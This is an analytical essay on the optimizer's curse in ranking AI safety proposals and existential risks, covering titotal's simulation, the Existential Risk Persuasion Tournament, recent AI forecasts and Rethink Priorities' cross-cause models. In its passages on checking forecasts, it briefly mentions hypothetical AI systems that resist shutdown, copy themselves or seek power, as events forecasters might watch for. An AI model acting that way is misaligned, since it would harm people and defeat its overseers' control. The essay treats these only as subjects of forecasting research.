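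Errors that options share are less of a problem for ranking. In an example from Smith and Winkler, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the analyst will pick an overestimated option. If both estimates always have the same error, that chance falls to 50%, and the chosen option's estimate is right on average.

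Impact estimates for AI safety proposals usually have at least one factor in common, the chance of an AI catastrophe. If proposals like the invented research programme all use the same figure for it, only the other four factors affect the ranking, which cuts the relevant uncertainty from a factor of 12 to a factor of 9. Any error in the shared figure still affects every estimate, and funding more proposals won't average it out. More evaluators may not help much either. In Arbuzov's model, twelve people whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent people.

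Fat-tailed true values can also weaken the curse, as titotal notes. If one charity really saves 1,000 lives and the rest save fewer than 200, errors of 50 lives will almost never change the winner, and its estimate will be right on average. But this assumes that errors don't grow with the true values. When an estimate is a product of guesses, errors multiply the true value instead of adding to it, so an estimate of 1,000 lives can be wrong by far more than 50. If the true values and the errors are both lognormal, their logarithms are normally distributed, so the curse returns, and the winner's estimate tends to be too high by a multiple rather than by a fixed number of lives.

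### Twenty AI safety proposals

The overestimate can be very large. Suppose a funder compared 18 equally good proposals, the number FutureSearch considered, and could estimate each one's cost-effectiveness to within a factor of 12. The proposal with the highest estimate would typically appear nearly 90 times as cost-effective as it really was. If the estimates were good to within a factor of 2, it would appear about 3.5 times as cost-effective as it really was.

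Real proposals differ, and so does the quality of the evidence for them. As an invented example, a funder has 20 proposals whose true costs are typically around $100 million per basis point and vary by a factor of 3 (one standard deviation on a log scale). Ten are grounded, such as training programmes with several years of results, and the funder can estimate their costs to within a factor of 2. The other ten are speculative research programmes, whose costs it can estimate only to within a factor of 12.

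| | Grounded | Speculative |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimated cost per basis point, typically | $14 million | $1.6 million |
| True cost of that proposal, typically | $24 million | $50 million |

About nine times in ten, the proposal with the best estimate is a speculative one. It looks more than eight times as cost-effective as the best grounded proposal but is typically about half as cost-effective. A funder who goes by expected value should compare means instead of typical values. Means favour uncertain projects, so the gap narrows, but the grounded proposal is still better, at about $20 million per basis point compared with $30 million for the speculative one. All of these figures are below the $100 million bar, so the ranking mistake does no harm if the funder can afford every proposal that meets the bar, but it matters if there is only enough money for one.

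Applicants can make this worse because they often supply the assumptions behind their own estimates. *Too Good To Be True?* (Espinosa and Ray, 2022) models agents who want a principal to keep them on and can change how noisy the signal of their quality is. The principal does best to keep only agents whose signals fall in a middle range, and to distrust extremely good signals. An applicant whose estimate relies on a long chain of hard-to-check steps has more room to produce an extreme figure than one who reports how many researchers a programme trained.

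A speculative proposal can still be the better choice. The example assumes that true impact varies equally in both groups, but many people in AI safety would reject that assumption, since a research breakthrough could matter far more than any training programme. Suppose the true costs of the speculative proposals also vary by a factor of 12. The best-looking one would then typically have an estimate of about $0.5 million per basis point and a true cost of about $7 million. The estimate would be too favourable by a factor of about 14, a larger error than the grounded proposal's, but the speculative proposal would still be more than three times as cost-effective. Which group the funder should choose from therefore depends on how widely true impact varies. The funder can't work that out from the estimates alone, because their spread combines real differences with error.

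## Has the optimizer's curse inflated the case for working on AI risk?

The same problem arises one step earlier, when people decide which threats to humanity to work on. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at about 1 in 10, a hundred times his figure for nuclear war. If AI ranks first among these threats partly because its estimate is too high, every impact estimate that starts from that figure is too high as well. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) uses a simulation to examine how large this effect could be.

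### One hundred imaginary threats

The simulation works as follows:

1. Draw 100 threats whose true probabilities of causing extinction follow a power law with an exponent of 2 and a minimum of 1 in 10 million. Under this law, making a threat ten times more dangerous makes threats at least that dangerous ten times rarer. About 90 of the 100 are below 1 in a million, and typically only one is above 1 in 100,000.
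2. Multiply each true probability by a random lognormal error with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so that about two thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. Reduce any estimate above 100% to 100%.
3. Pick the threat with the highest estimate.
4. Repeat several thousand times.

The top threat typically appears to have about a 1% chance of ending humanity, when its true chance is around one in a million. The median overestimate is a factor of about 60,000. In one run, the top threat had an estimated probability of 6.64% and a true probability of 0.00002%.

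The errors are this damaging because they are much larger than the real differences between threats. The true probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.43 orders of magnitude, compared with 2 for the errors. Real differences therefore account for less than 5% of the variance in the estimates, whereas they accounted for 80% among the grounded charities in titotal's earlier simulation. The threat with the highest estimate is typically only about twice as dangerous as one picked at random.

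titotal chose a power law because many measures of danger roughly follow one, including the energy of asteroid impacts and deaths in terrorist attacks, usually with an exponent between 2 and 3. The size of the errors is based on how widely experts disagree about existential risks.

### Changing the settings

titotal then varied the settings one at a time:

| Change | Effect on the median overestimate |
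|---|---|
| 10 threats instead of 100 | Falls to about 1,000 |
| 1,000 threats | Rises to about a million |
| Exponent of 4 | Little change |
| Exponent of 1.5 | Falls noticeably, but not dramatically |
| One more or one less order of magnitude of error | Rises or falls roughly 100-fold |

How many threats to count is debatable. Ord published estimates for ten, but titotal argues that ideas people considered and dismissed should count too. "Grey goo", the fear that tiny self-copying machines will consume everything, could have made the list if someone's rough calculation had come out differently.

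A bias that affects every threat equally doesn't change their ranking, so if people underestimate every threat 1,000-fold, the top one should still come out about 60 times too high. People may also overestimate threats. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% confident that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his attempt to be humble leads him to an answer 700 times too high.

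In another run, half the threats were "grounded", with errors of one order of magnitude, and half were "speculative", with errors of two. The top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one but was actually a quarter as dangerous. (Those figures fit a run with 100 threats of each kind. A direct calculation with 50 of each gives an apparent danger about 110 times as great and an actual danger a third as great.) Ord estimates that the risk from AI is a hundred times the risk from nuclear war, which is a smaller gap than the 175-fold one in this run. Someone who accepts his estimates but thinks the one for AI is much less certain could therefore consistently conclude that nuclear war is the greater threat.

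### Do the settings determine the answer?

Nearly all the true probabilities in the model lie within a hundredfold range, while the errors span about eight orders of magnitude. The commenter dan.pandori thought the range of true probabilities was much too narrow and the range of errors probably too wide.

titotal replied with a rerun that used an exponent of 1.5 and errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude. In the example shown, the most dangerous threat was 10 million times as dangerous as the least. Over many runs, the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold.

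That deals with the complaint about the narrow range, but it leaves the errors at a factor of 32, and their size matters more. Calculating the typical overestimate for the top of 100 threats under other settings gives roughly:

| Typical error in each estimate | Exponent of 2 | Exponent of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Factor of 10 | 120 | 14 |
| Factor of 32 | 4,000 | 350 |
| Factor of 100 | 60,000 | Over 10,000 |

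Ord has said that his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of 3. If that is the typical error, the curse is a modest problem. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls the figure surprisingly precise for this topic and suggests that even the order of magnitude may be uncertain. That criticism seems right, but it doesn't establish that errors of a factor of 100 are typical.

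Disagreement between experts is an imperfect guide to the error in their combined estimate, because their errors may be correlated. If 25 people have independent errors of a factor of 100, their geometric average is typically within a factor of 2.5 of the truth. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is typically within a factor of about 28. titotal gives reasons to expect correlation. For example, a prominent researcher might guess that a newly discovered threat has a 5% chance of ending humanity. Others anchor on that figure or defer to it, and it becomes the moderate view. If the researcher had said 0.1%, that might have become the moderate view instead. dan.pandori, who argued for smaller errors, conceded that his case was weak and that he mainly distrusted a model with such strange results.

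Another commenter, Jack_S, objected that the model excludes dangerous threats by assumption. The arithmetic supports him, since each threat has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having a true probability of 1% or more, and a list of 100 threats therefore contains one only about once in a thousand runs. titotal set the minimum true probability at 1 in 10 million so that the top estimates would resemble published ones. If the errors are assumed to be enormous, the true probabilities must be tiny for the estimates to match. The model therefore shows what follows from errors of that size, but provides no separate evidence that the true risks are small.

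titotal considers the power law the likeliest place for the argument to fail. The data behind it mostly compare events of one kind, such as small earthquakes with large ones, whereas the model compares AI with asteroids and pandemics. Nobody has data on how often different kinds of threat cause human extinction, so nobody can check the exponent. titotal also left out correlation between the errors for different threats, which would probably reduce the overestimate.

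### Did anyone pick AI from a list?

Jack_S's main objection is that AI risk did not become prominent by winning a ranking. He says several people identified it independently, often long before anyone put numbers on it, and the arguments persuaded others. He cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, who came to share the concern from a different intellectual tradition. If noise dominated the rankings, the winner should also change from one to the next, but AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics repeatedly come near the top.

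titotal answers that the lists aren't independent. Yudkowsky, who in 1999 thought war with nanotechnology was the top threat, switched to AI in the early 2000s and wrote about it in a book co-edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Ord later worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. An early overestimate could have spread through these connections, though titotal admits that it is harder to tell such a story about nuclear war. People who have only ever estimated AI risk aren't exempt either, because they are asked about AI and not supervolcanoes precisely because someone else ranked AI highly.

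An error could have spread through these connections, but a sound argument would have too. A better test is evidence that arrived after AI had been singled out, since it wasn't selected for making the risk look high. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes dramatic advances within a single year in AI's autonomy, cyber capability and ability to speed up AI research.

Those advances bear mainly on the first two of Carlsmith's six premises, that it is possible to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and that there are strong incentives to do so. If we now accept both, his other four multiply to about 10%. If that is 60,000 times too high, their true product is about 1 in 600,000. Someone could believe this, but only with great confidence that people will control such systems or that losing control would be harmless. Similarly, lowering the risk this far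 seemed to the commenter Daniel_Friedrich to require confidence that AI will depart from current trends, which is odd for an argument based on humility.

The newer evidence is much weaker on the remaining premises. Axios reports that Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment. This is an informed judgement rather than an observation, and others who share it may share its errors. GiveWell cut its estimate for deworming programmes to about an eighth because it depended so heavily on one trial. titotal found no comparable adjustment in estimates of existential risk, for which there are no trials.

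A large reduction in the estimate for AI therefore requires either an argument specific to AI or a strong belief that nearly all threats have tiny probabilities. A smaller reduction is easier to defend, because the four remaining premises still depend on judgement and the people judging them influence each other.

### What would follow for funders

Even a small reduction in the estimated risk can change a decision. The hypothetical research programme costs $33 million per basis point if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%. If the chance is less than about a third of that, the programme no longer meets the $100 million bar. If 10% is too high by a factor of 60,000, the cost rises to $2 trillion per basis point.

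That figure is a median, but a funder who believed the model should use the mean, because expected value depends on it. Among threats with an estimate of 10%, the model's median true probability is about 1 in 2.3 million, but the mean is about 1 in 32,000 because a few of the threats are very dangerous. Using the mean reduces the estimate by a factor of about 3,000. The programme then costs about $105 billion per basis point, which is still a thousand times the bar.

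The reduction would not reorder AI safety proposals that share the same chance of catastrophe, and it wouldn't necessarily move money to another threat. The commenter MaxReith pointed out that the threat with the highest estimate is still the best choice unless some estimates are much more reliable than others.

titotal calls it "straight up crazy" to put all one's effort into a single existential risk, and one commenter thought that diversification followed trivially from the curse. Others disagreed. If the thousandth person working on a threat achieves as much as the first, spreading people out doesn't raise the expected benefit. It does if each additional person achieves less. This matters a great deal to a funder spending hundreds of millions of dollars, but hardly at all to someone choosing one job.

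The value of working on a threat also depends on more than its probability. A threat that is a tenth as likely as another is the better choice if a dollar removes more than ten times as large a share of it. One commenter, simon, argued that funders should estimate the risk and the effect of the work together, and that they may have better priors about whether an intervention will succeed than about whether humanity will survive. Uncertainty can itself be a reason to fund research. Jack_S noted that finding out whether a speculative threat is real could redirect many other people's efforts.

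A higher risk doesn't always make reducing it more valuable. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that, across a range of assumptions, believing the risk is high tends to weaken the case for reducing it. Suppose the total risk of extinction is the same every century. If it is 10%, a humanity that survives this century can expect about ten centuries in all; if it is 0.1%, about a thousand. Removing a tenth of this century's risk then gains 1% of ten centuries or 0.01% of a thousand, which are both a tenth of a century. Overestimating the total risk would therefore not inflate the estimated value of that work. But if AI is a temporary danger and later centuries are safe, the length of the future after this century no longer depends on the risk estimate, so the estimated value of the work is proportional to it.

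Some arguments for AI safety work don't involve ranking threats. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues for urgent investigation and precautions if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology that humanity can't be confident of surviving. That condition can hold even if the chance of extinction is far below 1%, so the simulation doesn't refute the argument. However, a funder can't use the argument to work out the cost of reducing risk by one basis point.

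Extinction is also not the only harm at stake. titotal thinks extinction from any of these threats is very unlikely but still wants people to work on preventing bioterrorism and nuclear attacks. A project that makes it harder to use AI to start a pandemic could save millions of lives even if the chance of extinction is close to zero, and an estimate in basis points of extinction risk would leave those lives out.

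## Can the most important inputs be checked?

Nobody can look up the true chance of an AI catastrophe, and we would learn little about it by waiting to see whether one happens. Some other inputs to an impact estimate are easier to check, though often only partly.

### What could test each input

The probability of catastrophe is a forecast about a single event. Suppose one group puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, another at 0.38%, and an onlooker finds them equally credible. If humanity survives to 2100, the onlooker should favour the lower figure, but only by 50.7% to 49.3%, since both groups thought survival very likely. Extinction would favour the higher figure, but nobody would be left to use that evidence. A smaller disaster, such as an AI system that resists shutdown and kills many people, would be much stronger evidence than survival and could come at any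 time.

The share of the risk that a line of work can remove is partly testable within a few years. Researchers can test whether a safety technique works on today's models, and funders can count how many projects succeed. If a funder estimates that each of 100 unrelated programmes has a 5% chance of success and none succeeds, the estimate was almost certainly too high, because a true 5% chance would produce that result less than 1% of the time. But success here means only that a technique works on systems people can test, and nobody can test it on a far more capable system until someone builds one. Even then, a good outcome could have many causes, so it wouldn't reveal how much of the risk the technique removed.

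A funder can estimate how often work would have gone unfunded without its grant by following the proposals it turned down. If other funders paid for 14 out of 20 of them within two years, 30% is a reasonable first guess. That is probably too high for the proposals the funder accepted, since better proposals attract other funders more easily. Choosing at random among proposals near the funding cutoff would remove this bias.

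The value at stake depends partly on how many people are alive today, which is known, and how many would live later if humanity survives, which nobody will learn for centuries. It also depends on how much weight those future people should get, which no observation can settle. Measuring impact in basis points of risk reduction avoids these problems, but only for comparisons between projects that reduce the same risk.

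### Whether a project helps or harms

An error in any of those inputs makes an estimate too large or too small, and an error about the chance of doing harm can also give it the wrong sign. The hypothetical research programme has an expected benefit of 0.3 basis points. If there is also a 1% chance that it raises the risk by 30 basis points, perhaps by speeding up AI development, the expected benefit falls to zero. If the chance is 2%, the programme has a net expected harm of 0.3 basis points, as large as the benefit the funder expected. The funder would find it very hard to justify choosing 1% over 2%.

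To check whether safety research has made a catastrophe more likely by speeding up AI, a funder would first need to find out whether AI companies had used the research in their products, which is possible within a few years. Estimating how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result is much harder, because many other things affect the pace. The funder would then have to estimate whether the earlier arrival made a catastrophe more likely, which involves all the difficulties of estimating the risk itself.

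*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers a similar question about science as a whole, which can bring dangerous technologies as well as benefits. It uses a 2022 forecasting tournament as its "gold standard" for the danger from biological catastrophes, but warns that the forecasts aren't necessarily correct. The same tournament produced some of the most careful estimates of the risk from AI.

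### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-range questions. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and later saw the forecasts and arguments of other groups. They could win prizes for persuasive explanations.

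Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the institute used a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and earned more if they were right. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reported these median forecasts:

| AI causes human extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
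| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The question counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. The two groups were closer on the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, which they put at 2.13% and 12%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of debate did not materially change either group's views. The researchers suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, since any embarrassment from a wrong forecast was so distant. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

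Participants who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of the risk. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. This would be a reason to prefer the lower figures if people who are good at predicting others' opinions were also good at predicting the distant future, but there is little evidence on that. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other.

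Both medians could easily have been different. A reader of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's summary of the tournament, pointed to a survey in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants. The choice of experts matters too. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

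### The first check on accuracy

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results. Experts working in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

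Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The experts' better result on AI is weaker evidence than four separate successes would be, because all four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, expecting hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

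The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their views on long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. The accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the others, so a funder has little basis for choosing between 0.38% and 3%. Forecasting skill may still be relevant to long-run risk, because a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise makes correlations harder to detect.

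The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, and these will also have clear answers. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) notes that such questions are unlike the messy problems people face in practice. Whether a grant reduced the risk of catastrophe is one of those messy problems.

### Newer forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have since raised their expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel it surveyed in April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms all but the best human professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at up to five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected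 it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The panel also forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open. Most of the predicted increase had therefore happened more than seven months before the end of the year.

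In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and most forecasters had expected less. The best score reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though nobody has formally validated the result yet, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

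Some other forecasts had smaller errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on a test of cybersecurity skills. Todd also notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Forecasting AI capabilities was therefore a different task from forecasting their economic effects.

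### Why this doesn't validate impact estimates

A funder might reasonably give more weight to people who foresaw this progress. Their record supports their views on how soon powerful AI will arrive, which is one part of the first factor in the invented programme. It provides little evidence about whether people will control such systems, and almost no evidence about whether a particular $10 million will help. Two funders could agree on every future benchmark score and still disagree about whether the research has a 5% or a 0.5% chance of success. Their estimates of its impact would differ tenfold, and they could not use benchmark scores to determine who was right.

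Most of the disagreement about the risk itself also remains when forecasters assume the same AI capabilities. In a follow-up survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

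In a 2023 project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. They disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

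Evidence that AI is advancing faster than expected could raise or lower an impact estimate. Faster progress probably makes a catastrophe within the next few decades more likely, which increases the value of preventing one. But a research programme that needs five years will finish too late if dangerous AI arrives in three.

### Partial checks

Forecasters can look for events that should change their minds before the outcome is known. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 people and turned their suggestions into 75 questions with clear answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers used these answers to calculate how informative each question was, on a scale where 100% is as informative as learning whether the extinction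 happens.

The best question, which scored 6.3%, asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. Another, which scored 3.6% and will be answered by 2030, asked whether AI systems would do something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The highest score among ten of the most popular AI questions on forecasting websites was only 0.28%. Eight people is a very small sample, but the scores suggest that the events forecasters usually follow would barely change these people's views on extinction.

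The 2023 project had similar results. One of its best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average. The worried group mostly wanted evidence about alignment research, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways, so an experiment that convinced one group might not interest the other.

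People also disagree about what a test result means. METR (2025) worked with the institute on a pilot survey that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow from hypothetical results on AI's ability to do AI research, and it reports significant disagreement about how to interpret them. Some people expect AI that can automate this research to transform the economy, and others are sceptical.

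For each grant, the funder can write down predictions that someone can score in a year or two, such as predictions about whether the team will publish a working method, whether an AI company will adopt it and whether another team will get there first. Over many grants, the scores would show whether the funder is too optimistic about these early steps. They wouldn't test the last step, which is whether adopting the method lowers the risk of catastrophe.

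It is easier to ask several people to estimate the same input independently. If five evaluators put a programme's chance of success at anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the funder has reason not to rely on its own estimate of 5%. Close agreement is harder to interpret, because the evaluators may have read the same reports. Combining forecasts improved accuracy in the tournament on questions with known answers, but that doesn't establish that taking the median helps as much on a question like extinction.

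### Information in a number nobody can check

*The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* (2023) argues that the tournament's long-range forecasts are more like opinion polls than predictions, and that researchers need conclusive evidence of such forecasts' accuracy before using them to advise policymakers. Most past forecasts can't meet this demanding standard either, because long-range forecasts are often too vague to score or depend on data that people later stop collecting, as Open Philanthropy points out.

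Some long-range forecasts have been informative. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders, so expertise can help over decades on some subjects. Forecasts of human extinction from AI lack two advantages that these predictions had: the subjects were chosen because they change slowly, and the predictions could be compared with what actually happened.

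A probability that can't be checked can still be informative if other people can examine the reasons behind it. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe can say which evidence would raise the estimate to 20% or lower it to 5%. Others can then see whether that evidence appears and whether the person changes the estimate accordingly. This doesn't show whether the 10% was right, but it tests the person's consistency and distinguishes a considered judgement from a number picked to sound reasonable.

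Some conclusions also hold across very different probabilities. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 between efforts to reduce existential risks, both superforecasters and experts in the tournament gave the largest share to AI. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as they would to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. That is sensible for a government deciding whether to act at all, but a funder choosing between grants needs more precision, because the invented programme easily clears the $100 million bar if the chance of catastrophe is 25% but not if it is 1%.

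## How much do funding decisions change when assumptions change?

A funder who can't check an input can still vary it and see whether the decision changes, which is called sensitivity analysis. A decision is robust if it stays the same under all the assumptions the funder finds reasonable. Rethink Priorities has built two models that compare AI safety with other causes, and small changes to either model can have very large effects on its results.

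### The 2023 model

In 2023, Rethink Priorities released its first cross-cause model, a Monte Carlo simulation with 150,000 runs that let users supply their own distributions. For projects meant to prevent extinction, it also simulated the events themselves, such as whether the project works, whether a catastrophe happens and how long humanity survives afterwards.

The placeholder AI project had a 97.3% chance of having no effect. In the other 2.7% of cases, it had a 70% chance of helping and a 30% chance of doing harm. It therefore had a 1.89% chance of helping and a 0.81% chance of doing harm. The harm was assumed to be 30% as large as the benefit, so if a success is worth 1, the expected value is 0.0189 − 0.0081 × 0.3, or about 0.016.

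That sum is easy to calculate directly but hard to estimate by simulation. When the model allowed for a long future, the average of 150,000 runs was positive in some batches and negative in others, and it took billions of runs to stabilize. To see why, suppose that a success lowers the chance of extinction by 1 basis point (an invented figure). A batch of 150,000 runs then contains, on average, only 0.28 runs in which the project prevents extinction, and about three quarters of batches contain none. A batch with an extinction the project caused and none it prevented has a negative average. A billion runs would contain about 1,890 prevented extinctions and 243 caused ones, enough for a stable average.

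More computing power fixes that problem, but it doesn't make the inputs less uncertain. In the model, the value of preventing extinction depended mostly on how long humanity's descendants survive and how fast they spread through space, and nobody knows either. By default, the model stopped counting value after a thousand years. If a user allowed for rapid expansion into space, the expected value became extremely high, almost regardless of how unlikely that expansion was.

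The model also drew every input independently. Rethink Priorities pointed out that if projects are more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would spread quickly, their expected value could be massively negative. A user could miss this even after changing every number in the model, because the inputs would still be drawn independently.

### The 2026 model

The Cross-Cause Fund, which Rethink Priorities (2026) launched in May, divides donations between eight funds. One is Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund. The model behind it works as follows:

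1. Estimate each fund's effects, such as years of human life saved, in six periods running from the next five years to more than 500 years away.
2. Define several worldviews. Each has moral weights for different kinds of benefit, a weight for each period and an attitude to risk. The launch version had 14.
3. Score every fund under every worldview. For each kind of benefit, multiply the effect in each period by that period's weight, add up the results and multiply by the moral weight. The fund's score is the total across all its benefits.
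4. Combine the worldviews and allocate the budget in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as it receives money.

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives examples using data from 31 March 2026. The first uses a single, risk-neutral worldview in which only humans count, and the weight given to effects falls from 1 for the next five years to 0.1 for everything after 500 years. GiveWell's fund scores 20,024. The funds that work on catastrophic risks have estimated effects of around 10^32 life-years in the last period, because preventing extinction would save all later generations. Even at a weight of 0.1, they score around 10^31.

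The walkthrough then changes only the attitude to risk. An "upside-skeptical" donor gives full weight to every simulated outcome up to the 97.5th percentile. Above that, the weight falls to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero at the 99.9th.

| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Upside-sceptical score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (pandemics) | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
| Longview nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.21 × 10^29 |
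| Longview AI fund | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

With $10 million to give, the risk-neutral donor should fund only Sentinel Bio and the sceptical donor should fund only GiveWell.

### Why the sign changes

Suppose a project has a 2% chance of an outcome worth +100, a 1% chance of one worth −50 and a 97% chance of no effect. Its expected value is 2 − 0.5, or +1.5. If the donor ignores the best outcome, the expected value falls to −0.5.

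Rethink Priorities explains the negative scores by describing the most likely outcome as slightly harmful, but scores can be negative even when it isn't. In the small example, the most likely outcome is no effect, and the average is negative because the donor ignores the rare successes but counts the rare failures in full. Ignoring the rare failures as well would give zero. Michael St Jules, a commenter on the launch post, mentions the option of discounting extreme benefits and extreme harms symmetrically. The score also depends on the cutoff. A donor who ignored only the top 1% of outcomes would still count half the chance of success, and the project would be worth +0.5.

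The AI fund's benefits and harms can be roughly estimated from its two published scores. The best outcomes, which the sceptical donor removes, add about 2.8 × 10^31 to the score, and everything else subtracts about 2.7 × 10^31. These nearly cancel, leaving a risk-neutral score of 1.10 × 10^30. That score would fall to zero if the best outcomes were only about 4% less valuable. For Sentinel Bio, they would have to be about 96% less valuable.

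The highest simulated values are the most likely to come from mistaken inputs, which is a good reason to distrust the top of a distribution. But a rule like this also penalises any project that really does have a small chance of a large benefit. The invented $10 million research programme has a 1.5% chance of making a difference, so all of its benefit lies above the 97.5th percentile. The rule cuts its expected benefit about a hundredfold, from 0.3 to 0.003 basis points, and raises its estimated cost from $33 million to over $3 billion per basis point.

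Applying the rule to a whole portfolio gives a very different answer. If a funder backs 100 such programmes, and their successes are independent and add up, there is a 78% chance that at least one makes a difference. The rule then lowers the expected total only from 30 basis points to about 28. A sceptical funder therefore has to decide whether to judge the grants separately or together. The argument for judging them together is strong if the main worry is bad luck, but weaker if it is a mistake that all 100 estimates share, such as too high a chance of catastrophe.

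### Fragile estimates and fragile decisions

An estimate can be sensitive to assumptions even when the funding decision isn't. The AI fund's score changes sign in the table, but the fund receives nothing under either attitude to risk or in any of the walkthrough's other examples. By contrast, GiveWell's score changes by only about 1%, but its share of the $10 million goes from nothing to all of it, because the funds that scored higher under one attitude to risk have negative scores under the other.

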